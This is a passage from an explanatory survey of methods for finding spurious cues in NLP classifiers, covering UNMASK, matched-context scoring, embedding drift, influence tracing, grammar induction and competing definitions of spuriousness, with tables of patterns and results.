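UNMASK tests whether a classifier uses a pattern by having GPT-4o make counterfactual edits, which remove the pattern from a text without changing its correct label. The synonym-substitution test is a narrower version of this that swaps only one word. UNMASK instructs GPT-4o not to make simple synonym swaps, because the new word could still carry the cue.

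The pattern's own code checks that the pattern has gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then labels the edited text without being told the original label, and the program rejects the edit if the two labels differ. For each accepted edit, the shift in the classifier's output is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where y is the label that goes with the pattern. The formula as printed has the edited text in both terms, so it would always give zero, but the surrounding definition makes the intended order clear. If BERT gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.92 before the edit and 0.80 after it, the shift is −0.12, or −12 points. UNMASK confirms a pattern if the average shift is below −3 points and a t-test gives less than a 1% chance of so large a shift arising from random variation.

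The table shows the ten patterns for MNLI. The shifts appear to be BERT's.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | follows | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | follows | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
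| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
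| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

UNMASK confirmed the same nine patterns for BERT and the same six for RoBERTa in each of three training runs. The nine BERT patterns amount to about three cues, since three measure overlap, five involve negative or absolute words, and one is length. Earlier researchers had already reported overlap and negation. The odds ratio of 2.86 is for a list of 21 negation words, although the paper's introduction gives it for "never" alone.

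Ravuru and Srivastava cite the pattern with the odds ratio of 10.01 as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a strongly associated pattern. But they had only 27 edited examples for it, and its average shift was larger than those of two confirmed patterns. They calculate that their test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which seems to assume a 5% significance level. At the 1% level they list for this stage, the chance is about 15%, and a reliable test would need around 120 edited examples. The result therefore doesn't establish whether BERT uses the pattern.

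Comparing BERT with RoBERTa provides better evidence for the same claim. Removing "no" or "none" from 78 examples lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by several points but barely changed RoBERTa's, though both models were trained on the same data.

### Can the edits be trusted?

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments. The label was still correct after 94 of the edits, and 98 had removed the pattern. On MNLI alone, the label was still correct after 45 of 50 edits. The five failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which weakens a contradiction without clearly removing it.

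Even a few such failures matter when the measured effects are small. If one edit in ten makes a contradiction doubtful, and a sound classifier lowers the probability of contradiction by 60 points in those cases, the average shift is −6 points, which is close to the smallest confirmed effects. RoBERTa again provides a partial check, because its probabilities would also have fallen if the edits had made many labels doubtful. For the three patterns confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's probabilities fell by less than 3 points.

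The edits can also fail to remove the negation. In one example, the second sentence denies that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, using "neither", "nor" and "no one". GPT-4o rewrote it with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of 21 words, but a classifier that links negation to contradiction could still use it. This error makes the shift too small.

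Other errors make the estimate of the pattern's effect too large. In the edited examples, the pattern originally agreed with the correct label, so the classifier was probably confident about most of them, and almost any rewrite could lower its confidence. Leaving two sentences with at most two words in common requires a very thorough rewrite, which may account for some of the 15-point shift. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the edited texts with the originals. Comparing them with texts that GPT-4o had rewritten equally heavily, while keeping the pattern, would separate the effect of removing the pattern from the effect of rewriting.

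The Nepal edit removed four of the ten patterns at once, and the program attributed the whole shift to each of them, as it normally does when a text contains several patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each reported shift is therefore an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

### Toxic comments

On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, UNMASK again selected ten patterns and confirmed all of them for both models. Six of the patterns contain words for groups of people, and together they cover all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identities that annotators had marked in the data.

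A simpler search ranks single words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. Its top ten words were all insults and included none of the eight identities.

To test whether better patterns lead to a better classifier, Ravuru and Srivastava used each set of patterns to select training comments in which pattern and label were balanced, then retrained BERT's last layer on them. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each identity, and measured accuracy on each. Accuracy on the worst group was 59.0% before retraining, 64.8% with the single words, 68.2% with single words that had passed UNMASK's statistical filters, and 71.8% with UNMASK's own patterns. In earlier research, retraining with hand-labelled groups gave 70.1%.

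The order reversed with a different remedy, in which a small model learns from the patterns alone and the main model concentrates on the examples the small one gets wrong. UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0% and the single words 69.3%. For all eight identities, the classifier trained with UNMASK's patterns did better on harmless comments and worse on toxic ones. Average accuracy over the 16 groups differed by less than a point. Whether UNMASK's patterns are preferable therefore depends on the remedy and on which errors matter more.

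The edits test whether a model uses a pattern, not whether it should. Removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid", one of the confirmed patterns, produced the largest shift, −66.8 points for BERT. But these words are genuine tokens, because an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Deciding which patterns are spurious is mostly left to GPT-4o, which is instructed to propose only patterns that the task doesn't require.

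### Why no sentiment words were confirmed

GPT-4o also proposed genuine words for film reviews. The ten patterns that UNMASK selected for IMDB and the ten for SST-2 are all lists of opinion words or phrases, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Eight on IMDB and five on SST-2 occurred in enough texts for the program to test them. It confirmed none of them, and the average shifts were −0.67 points on IMDB and −0.26 points on SST-2.

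Ravuru and Srivastava give two explanations for this. In the main text, they say sentiment words are what the task measures, so a sound test shouldn't flag them. In an appendix, they say the classifier has learned to ignore the correlations. The second explanation is hard to believe, since BERT classified 92% of the IMDB reviews correctly and presumably used words like "terrible" to do so.

A simpler explanation is that the edited reviews still gave BERT good reason to keep its prediction. GPT-4o had to remove "terrible" while keeping the review negative, so the edited review still expressed a low opinion in some other way. A small shift in the prediction means that the rest of the edited text was enough to support the label, but BERT could still have relied heavily on "terrible" in the original review.

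By the same reasoning, the test could miss a spurious word. Removing Spielberg's name from an enthusiastic review leaves plenty of praise, so the probability of "positive" may barely change. The reasoning also makes the 66.8-point shift for insults puzzling, because a comment that stayed toxic should still have looked toxic to BERT. Either BERT recognises few kinds of toxicity other than explicit insults, or many of the edits made the comments less toxic. The reviewer checked only five edits for that pattern.

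A classifier may still use spurious cues even if no patterns are confirmed. The ten patterns for IMDB didn't include numerical ratings, which BERT models are known to use. Ravuru and Srivastava also used only one model and one training run in this experiment.

### Patterns in preference data

UNMASK's first stages don't need a classifier, so researchers can also use them to search a dataset on its own. Ravuru and Srivastava applied them to RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses that developers use to evaluate reward models. Reward models score language models' responses during training.

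| Part of the data | Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | preferred | 25.5 |
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal | preferred | 161 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | preferred | 22.7 |
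| Factuality | Section headings | preferred | 2.83 |

Several of these concern length and layout, which a list of important words cannot show. In a sixth subset of the data, which covers following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed the filters.

No reward model was involved, so these correlations describe the dataset and don't show what any model has learned. Some may not be spurious. For example, people probably preferred responses that refused to disclose someone's personal information because of the refusal. Others are plainly accidental, such as the correlation between preferred responses and the names of the houses in *Harry Potter* in one part of the data.

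Ravuru and Srivastava say their program can't find cues such as topic and style, because nobody can write a fixed rule for them. The program's dependence on a commercial model is less of a limitation. When they repeated the search on MNLI with an open model in place of GPT-4o, it found overlap, negation and length again, and another language model used for the comparison matched eight of the ten patterns.

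### Comparing words in matched contexts

Wang and Culotta's 2020 method still works word by word, but it can test names, which have no synonyms. For each sentence containing a word, it takes up to five words on either side and finds the most similar context around a different word in the data. It then compares the labels people gave the two sentences.

For example, it matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. For "under the direction of spielberg" it finds "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences are positive. With labels of 1 and −1, the average effect of a word w that occurs in N sentences is

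τ(w) = (1/N) × Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match).

The match for "refreshing" contributes 1 − (−1) = 2, and the match for "spielberg" contributes 1 − 1 = 0. A word whose average contribution is near zero is probably spurious, because texts with other words in its place have the same label.

Good matches are often unavailable, and a poor match can differ in many other ways. Wang and Culotta therefore give a second classifier both τ and measures of how close the matches are. They train it on 100 to 270 words per dataset that people have marked as spurious or genuine.

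Wang and Culotta measured the result by AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier ranks a random spurious word above a random genuine one. AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets of reviews and comments, and between 0.70 and 0.74 when the classifier learned from words in one dataset and judged words in another for the same task. A developer could therefore reuse words marked in one dataset for another, though many errors would remain. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

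Removing the words most likely to be spurious from a simple review classifier raised its AUROC by up to 0.2 on film reviews and up to 0.3 on book reviews, in sentences where the word pointed to the wrong label. AUROC fell by about 0.2 where the word pointed to the right one. The method uses a pretrained BERT model to judge how similar two contexts are, but people assigned the labels it compares, so the matching doesn't show what a particular classifier has learned. The words tested are those with large weights in a word-counting classifier, and the second classifier also uses those weights.

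### Words that move during fine-tuning

Chew and colleagues (2023) instead compare the model's representations of words before and after fine-tuning. They give the model one word with no context, average its last-layer vectors, and find the words with the most similar averages.

Fine-tuning has evidently moved the names "spielberg" and "Canada" towards words that express the label each name goes with. Before fine-tuning on SST-2, the neighbours of "spielberg" include "spiegel", "rosenberg" and "goldberg", and afterwards they include "exquisite", "remarkable" and "lasting". In a classifier of toxic comments, "Canada" starts out near "Spain" and "Australia" and ends up near "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid".

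The spurious score measures that movement. The program finds a word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest afterwards, and a classifier gives each neighbour a probability for one label. The score is the average absolute difference in probability between corresponding neighbours. For example, if three neighbours before fine-tuning have probabilities of "positive" of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and the corresponding three afterwards have 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97, the score is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.37) / 3 = 0.39.

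Synonym substitution should distinguish "delicious" from "Spielberg" without a second dataset. The neighbours of "delicious" express approval even before fine-tuning, so replacing "delicious" with one of them changes the prediction little.

To test the score, Chew and colleagues selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. The word's score was 67.4 after training on these reviews and 0.09 after training on an ordinary selection. The score for "film", which they had not tied to a label, was 0.03 both times. Changes to the model's internal numbers during fine-tuning also seem to cause errors. After standard fine-tuning on the selected reviews, accuracy was 53.3% on ordinary reviews containing a word they had tied to a label. Penalising those changes raised it to 91.3%.

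On SST-2, annotators agreed that 53% of the 50 highest-scoring words were spurious, compared with 32% for Wang, Sridhar and colleagues' three-step method. The gap is hard to interpret because one group of annotators judged whether a word determined the sentiment of example sentences, while the other judged whether the word, shown alone, was causally related to the labels. The words annotators confirmed as spurious include "not", which can reverse the meaning of a review.

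The score also covers the model's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whether or not they occur in the training texts. "Default" and "void" are on the confirmed list, but the score doesn't show how many film reviews contain them or whether they have ever caused an error.

### Tracing a prediction to the training data

Highlighting every word of a sentence pair doesn't show that the words overlap, but the training examples that influenced the prediction may. Pezeshkpour and colleagues first look for training examples that influenced a wrong prediction, either by estimating how much the prediction would change if an example counted for more in training, or by choosing examples that the model represents similarly to the misclassified text. They then apply token attribution to those examples instead of to the misclassified text.

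If the highest scores in training pairs go mainly to words that occur in both sentences, a reader can see that word overlap matters. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this on HANS examples that BERT had misclassified. When they chose similar training examples and scored the tokens with integrated gradients, the top token was a shared word in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for a random choice.

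Much of that success may come from choosing similar examples, because the closest matches to a pair with complete overlap probably also have a lot of overlap. Choosing examples by estimated influence gave 39.5% with integrated gradients and 32.0% when every token counted equally, so token attribution added fairly little in that version.

The combined method also revealed a previously unreported cue in a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the influential training examples often had the same form. Rewording such questions as "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but the model reversed only 23%. The model evidently responded to the form of the question without using its meaning properly.

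Nine graduate students tried to identify cues that the experimenters had planted in film reviews, such as first names that occurred only in positive reviews. They found 47.0% of the cues with the combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients alone, and 3.7% when they saw only the influential reviews. With so few people, the difference between the first two figures is uncertain.

The main requirement is a set of texts on which the cue causes the model to make mistakes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose test reviews that all contained ratings, and sentence pairs that all overlapped. They call building such a set the biggest challenge, and a developer who doesn't suspect a cue has no obvious way to build one.

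### Finding phrases with a grammar

In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) use a program that learns a grammar from a dataset's texts without using the labels. The grammar has 96 symbols, each of which can produce words or combinations of other symbols with certain probabilities. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the texts as likely as possible. The program then divides each sentence into nested phrases and checks which phrases are associated with each label.

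Phrases with similar uses tend to fall under one symbol. In IMDB, a single symbol produced "3 out of 10", "my grade : d" and "1 / 2 from * * * *", so the grammar had grouped ratings together without being instructed to. Another symbol produced people's names. One group of names included Steven Seagal and the director Uwe Boll, and 95.5% of the 174 reviews that mentioned someone in it were negative. Another group included Walter Matthau and James Stewart, and 88.6% of the 751 reviews that mentioned someone in it were positive.

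The three-step method has trouble detecting names as spurious cues when each name is rare. Grouping names makes the pattern easier to see because it pools the reviews for many of them.

The program ranks phrases by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a phrase is present helps predict the label. Unlike the odds ratio, it favors common patterns. One of the unpopular names is stronger evidence of a review's label than a running time like "90 minutes", since only 76.7% of reviews that mention running times are negative. But 1,412 reviews mention running times, so running times score roughly twice as high.

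For pairs of sentences, the grammar produces both at once and aligns their words. An entry can record that the second sentence adds a word, or that the two sentences have different words in the same place, such as "man/woman". In SNLI, 91.1% of the 1,235 examples with opposite subjects like these were contradictions. A list of single words would contain "man" and "woman" but wouldn't show that the contrast between them was the cue.

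Friedman and colleagues then checked whether BERT used such contrasts. They took pairs that BERT had classified correctly and gave an object in the second sentence an adjective opposite to one in the first. In one example, the first sentence describes two black dogs splashing on a beach, and the edited second sentence says the dogs are playing with a white ball. The ball's colour doesn't contradict the dogs' colour, so the correct label is "neutral". BERT wrongly predicted "contradiction" for at least one such edit in 71.1% of the pairs.

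Some phrases on the list are not spurious cues. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" often does make the second sentence false. Friedman and colleagues let the user decide which patterns are undesirable. The computation for sentence pairs also grows very quickly with length, so the researchers could include only about 80% of SNLI and 70% of a set of paired questions. The method assumes that both sentences have roughly the same structure.

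### What each method needs and tests

| Method | What it needs | What it can express | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step method | A classifier, a second dataset, a source of synonyms | Single words | The model |
| Matched contexts | Labelled texts, a pretrained language model, and 100 to 270 words marked by people | Single words, including names | The data, for words chosen from a simple model |
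| Neighbouring words | The model before and after fine-tuning | Single words | The model |
| Influential training examples | A classifier, its training data, and texts where the cue misleads it | Words, and patterns that a person notices in the highlighted examples | The model |
| Grammar induction | Labelled texts, short ones if they come in pairs | Phrases, and differences between two sentences | The data, then the model if the user makes edits |
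| UNMASK | Labelled texts, a classifier, two language models | Anything that a short piece of code can check, including length, overlap and formatting | The data, then the model |

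## Can a word be spurious whatever sentence it stands in?

A list of spurious words labels each word the same way in every sentence. Chew and colleagues use Wang and colleagues' definition, so they count "performances" as spurious in film reviews and "excellent" as genuine. Wang and colleagues admit that such labels can be subjective and depend on context. Their workers confirmed "cannot" as spurious in Yelp reviews, but masking it in "I cannot recommend this place" removes the only sign that the customer is complaining.

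Whether "cannot" belongs on the list depends on what makes a link between a word and a label undesirable. Researchers proposed three accounts of this in 2021 and 2022.

### Words that should predict nothing by themselves

The strictest account comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

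p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every word xᵢ, so half the texts that contain the word have each label. They argue that tasks meant to test language understanding should all be like this. Any word that predicts the label by itself is then an artifact of the data, including "good" and "amazing".

Gardner and colleagues argue that people understand "amazing" after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how often reviewers choose the word, and a classifier can exploit it without learning how words combine. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels, but they object to it in data meant to test whether a machine understands language.

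To find artifacts, they compute a z-statistic for each word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. Suppose 60% of a word's occurrences are in positive texts, against an expected 50%. With 25 occurrences, z = 0.10 / 0.10 = 1, which often happens by chance. With 400 occurrences, z = 0.10 / 0.025 = 4, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 words.

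In SNLI, the older of the two inference datasets, they tested 28,000 words at once, which required a threshold of about 5. At that threshold, a word that is 60% positive counts as an artifact after about 615 occurrences, while one that is 51% positive needs about 61,000. The test therefore flags very common words with weak correlations. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the "neutral" label in SNLI.

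### How annotators create a correlation

Gardner and colleagues explain such correlations with a simple model of how people produce data. A person draws an example from an ideal, balanced source. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among the examples that remain, the share of "amazing" texts that are positive is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is one third and the source supplies 300 positive and 300 negative texts with "amazing", the person discards 100 of the negative ones. That leaves 300 positive texts out of 500, or 60%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the effect of habits, instructions and prejudices, not that people work this way.

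Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. The share stays at 60%, while z doubles each time the dataset quadruples. When the test was repeated on 24% of SNLI, far fewer words crossed the threshold.

They also showed that, under strong assumptions about independence, editing a dataset's texts repairs it only if the edits change the correct label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the correlations fell to a level that chance could explain. In film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the correlations were about as strong afterwards.

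To check whether a classifier uses such correlations, Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as its only input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. They caution that a word alone is a very unnatural input, so the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

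They make one exception to their rule. In a grammar task, a program decides whether a phrase like "of the house" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. English grammar nearly determines that answer, so they don't call the pattern an artifact. One could defend "amazing" in a similar way, since its meaning makes praise likely, but negation and sarcasm reverse that expectation more often than odd constructions break the pattern for "have" and "of".

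### Can a dataset be balanced for every word?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any single word can mislead a classifier and argue that the same is true of pairs of words. In their example, the four training texts are "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every word has a z-statistic of zero. Yet a classifier can memorise the four pairs, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

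Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but longer phrases cause the same problem. Once the balance covers combinations as long as the longest text, no text predicts its label, and a classifier has nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove all the spurious correlations while keeping enough information.

They also doubt that it would be desirable. Words have usual meanings, and readers rely on them when a sentence leaves something unsaid. A classifier without any such expectations would be worse at understanding ordinary text. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers have good reason to suppress.

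A word that usually indicates sentiment can still mislead a model in some sentences. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The sentence doesn't say whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. "Great" probably helped to cause this unjustified prediction, but no list of spurious words would contain it, because it is a standard example of a genuine token. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have the model decline to answer.

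### Pizza, negation and "delicious"

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) separates two properties that the competency definition treats as one. A word is informative if texts that contain it have one label more often than other texts do. The label is invariant to a word if replacing only that word would not change the correct label.

His toy model produces sentences in three parts, such as "the pizza / was / delicious". The first part names a food, the second is either plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and the third is a favourable or unfavourable description. Only the last two parts determine the sentiment. Three numbers control how often the parts occur together:

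- **α** links foods to sentiment. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α) / 2.
- **β₊** is the share of positive sentences that say "was delicious" instead of "wasn't disappointing".
- **β₋** is the share of negative sentences that say "was disappointing" instead of "wasn't delicious".

Suppose α is 0.5, β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.7, and the model produces 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, half about pizza and half about sushi.

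| Word | Sentences | Share with its more common label | z | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 100 | 75% positive | 5.0 | "sushi" leaves the label unchanged |
| wasn't | 40 | 75% negative | 3.2 | "was" reverses the label |
| delicious | 120 | 75% positive | 5.5 | "disappointing" reverses the label |

The z-statistics for "pizza" and "delicious" are almost the same, but only "pizza" is irrelevant to the sentiment. Eisenstein points out that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. How often words appear together tends to change between kinds of text much more than their meanings do, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail on new reviews than one that relies on "delicious".

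A word can also be essential to the label without being correlated with it. If α is 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are 0.5, no word predicts the label, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the label in every sentence.

That perfect balance requires three coincidences even in this tiny grammar, and Eisenstein concludes that it must be extremely rare in real language. Almost every word will correlate with some label, so a correlation alone can't justify calling a word spurious. He advises looking for words that correlate with the label even though changing them wouldn't change it. Finding these words requires knowledge of the task, for instance that an actor's identity shouldn't affect whether a review counts as favourable.

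This shows that a developer can't tell which words to worry about from the z-statistic alone, though it doesn't refute the claim that a balanced dataset would be a better test of understanding. Eisenstein also admits that his distinction doesn't separate "wasn't" from "delicious", since the label depends on both. Yet a strong link between negation and contradiction in inference data was one of the findings that started research on spurious cues.

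### Cues that are necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with negation by measuring two ways in which a label can depend on a word:

- **The probability of necessity (PN)** applies to texts that contain the word and have label y. It is the probability that the correct label would change if another word that fits took its place.
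- **The probability of sufficiency (PS)** applies to texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would change the correct label to y.

In one of their examples, the first sentence says that a differential adds up to a large sum over time, and the second says "The differential will not grow". The second contradicts the first, but nobody can tell that without seeing the "not". "Not" is therefore necessary in this pair, but it isn't sufficient for a contradiction in general. If one sentence says that a man is sleeping and the other says that he is tall, changing "tall" to "not tall" leaves the pair neutral.

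A director's name usually has a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS) near zero, so Joshi and colleagues call it irrelevant. They estimated PN by having a language model replace the cue in 20 examples and then judging the new labels themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for the overlap between two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. If each figure comes from 20 examples, the true value for negation could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94, but it is still clearly higher than the value for punctuation.

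Both probabilities depend on the sentence, so the figure for a word is an average over sentences. For example, "not" is unnecessary when one sentence describes a happy woman and the other says she angrily remarks "This will not work!", because her anger already contradicts the first sentence. The film title "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but it is relevant when the review says another film was on a similar level to *Titanic*.

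Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that this makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, since almost any word can fail to determine the label in some context. In practice, they suggest treating words with a high PS as genuine. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they don't want a classifier to stop relying on every spurious word. They think it should use "not" together with the words around it, and that it goes wrong only if it predicts "contradiction" or "negative" whenever "not" appears.

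### Why deleting a necessary cue does harm

Without "not", "good" and "not good" look the same to a classifier, so it loses the combination as well as the word. Joshi and colleagues tested this on a RoBERTa model's internal representations by repeatedly removing whatever a simple classifier could use to detect a cue. After they removed most of the information about overlap between sentences, accuracy fell sharply on the pairs where overlap was misleading. Removing information about a planted "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

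In another experiment, they trained a model only on pairs with a lot of overlap, with all the labels equally common. It still did poorly on pairs with little overlap, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. Pairs with little overlap may require other skills, such as knowing that northern Canada is cold. When the cue was "!!" instead, models did about equally well with and without it. A drop in accuracy on texts that lack a necessary cue therefore doesn't prove that the classifier was using the cue as a shortcut.

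The same difficulty affects HANS, the test set built around overlap. Changing the correct label while keeping the overlap fixed means changing something else in the sentences, and that change may be hard for a model to understand regardless of overlap. On high-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of those from HANS and 93.6% of those from MNLI. BERT was right on 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS relies on constructions like the passive, which Joshi and colleagues say are rare in MNLI, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the failure.

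Different cues therefore need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which make changes that shouldn't affect the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. Swapping directors' names is an invariance test, while adding or removing "not" is a sensitivity test, which a classifier fails if its prediction stays the same.

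### Four words and three detection steps

The table applies the three accounts to four words. It assumes that each word occurs with one label more often than chance would explain.

| Word | Competency problems | Informativeness and invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | artifact | spurious, since another director's name keeps the label | irrelevant |
| burgers | artifact | spurious, since "pancakes" keeps the label | irrelevant |
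| not | artifact | not spurious, since removing it can reverse the label | necessary, not sufficient |
| delicious | artifact | not spurious, since "disgusting" can reverse the label | often necessary in short texts, not always sufficient |

These judgments about which words are spurious apply to typical sentences. An exception is "He is no Spielberg", where the name helps express an opinion and replacing it with the name of a notoriously bad director could change the label.

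A word's PN depends on the rest of the review. In the one-line review "The soup was delicious", the word "delicious" is necessary for the positive label. But a page of praise stays positive without it, and adding it to a page of complaints doesn't make the review positive. In such long reviews, both probabilities would be close to zero, as they are for "Spielberg", so averaging over them could make most words of praise look irrelevant.

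The competency account supports only the extraction step of Wang and colleagues' three-step method. Under that account, the words of praise that extraction listed for SST-2 would be correctly identified as spurious if they occurred often enough to pass the z-test, and the later steps would make the list worse by removing them. Even extraction is an imperfect test, because a classifier that correctly handles "not good" also has to use "good", which will often get a high attribution score.

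Eisenstein argues that meanings are more stable than frequencies, which supports comparing datasets by how each word relates to the correct label rather than by importance scores. His distinction also gives little reason to sort words by substituting synonyms, because replacing either "delicious" or "burgers" with a good synonym leaves the correct label unchanged. The two words differ when the replacement has another meaning, since changing "delicious" to "disgusting" in a sentence about soup changes the correct label, while changing "burgers" to "pancakes" normally doesn't.

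Estimating PN requires that kind of replacement and then a new judgement of the correct label, which none of the three steps includes. "Not" is probably important in both film and restaurant reviews, and if so, the comparison drops it from the list of possible spurious tokens. That keeps the program from masking a necessary word, but the program also won't detect a classifier that treats every "not" as a sign of a negative review.

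### What did the annotators' question measure?

Wang and colleagues told their workers that a word determines the sentiment if it is "a determining factor". That could mean either that the word is necessary for the sentiment or that it is sufficient. In "The pasta was not good", "not" is necessary but wouldn't make a sentence negative by itself, so a worker could reasonably answer yes or no. In "a terrific, heartfelt film", neither adjective is necessary, because the other would keep the review positive.

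The workers accepted nearly all of the top SST-2 words, such as "terrific", as genuine but rejected "cannot". Their answers therefore seem closer to judgments of sufficiency, or simply of whether a word expresses an opinion by itself. This is a guess from a few published words, but it would explain why a necessary word was listed as spurious.

Because the workers went by the majority of sentences, their answers can also hide exceptions. Suppose "recycled" describes a stale plot in two sentences and a container in three. The majority answer is "no", so the program masks the word in all five, including the two where it expresses the criticism. The workers largely agreed with one another, which shows that they understood the question in similar ways, but not that one answer fits every sentence.

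Judging a word without seeing it in a sentence can be even more misleading. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon reviews and found that "problems" predicted positive sentiment. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted negative sentiment. These classifiers reached an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews of the same kinds of product, so the associations were probably not accidents of the training data. Customers expect parts to fit, so they mention fit mainly when a part doesn't. "Problems" may predict positive sentiment because it appears in phrases like "no problems".

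In "it did not fit", the word "fit" is part of the complaint, and replacing it with "break" would turn the complaint into praise. Someone who saw only "fit" and the label "negative" would probably call the association spurious. The same problem could affect the judgments Chew and colleagues collected, because their annotators saw the words without context.

### Spurious for what purpose?

In a later reply, Bell and Wang (2024; journal version 2026) question whether spuriousness is a property of the data at all. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, they reviewed 287 papers and recorded one or more reasons why each treated a correlation as undesirable.

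| Reason | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't hold for new data | 126 | 44% |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 | 18% |
| It isn't causal | 12 | 4% |

Bell and Wang conclude that calling a correlation spurious usually expresses what a developer wants from a model. Their counts, which cover images as well as text, show how researchers use the word but not which use is correct. The reasons they identify for calling a correlation spurious can conflict. For example, a correlation may hold in all available data and still be harmful, or it may be reliable even though no person would use it.

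Wang and colleagues define spurious tokens causally, but their procedure also uses other criteria. The cross-dataset comparison identifies words that are useful in one dataset but not in others, the workers judge whether a word is relevant to the sentiment, and the experiment with surgeons and physicians concerns harm. A word can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. If most surgeons are men in every available collection of biographies, "she" will help to predict "physician" in all of them, so a search for unstable correlations won't flag it. A developer who wants to treat female surgeons fairly still has good reason to put "she" on the list of spurious tokens.
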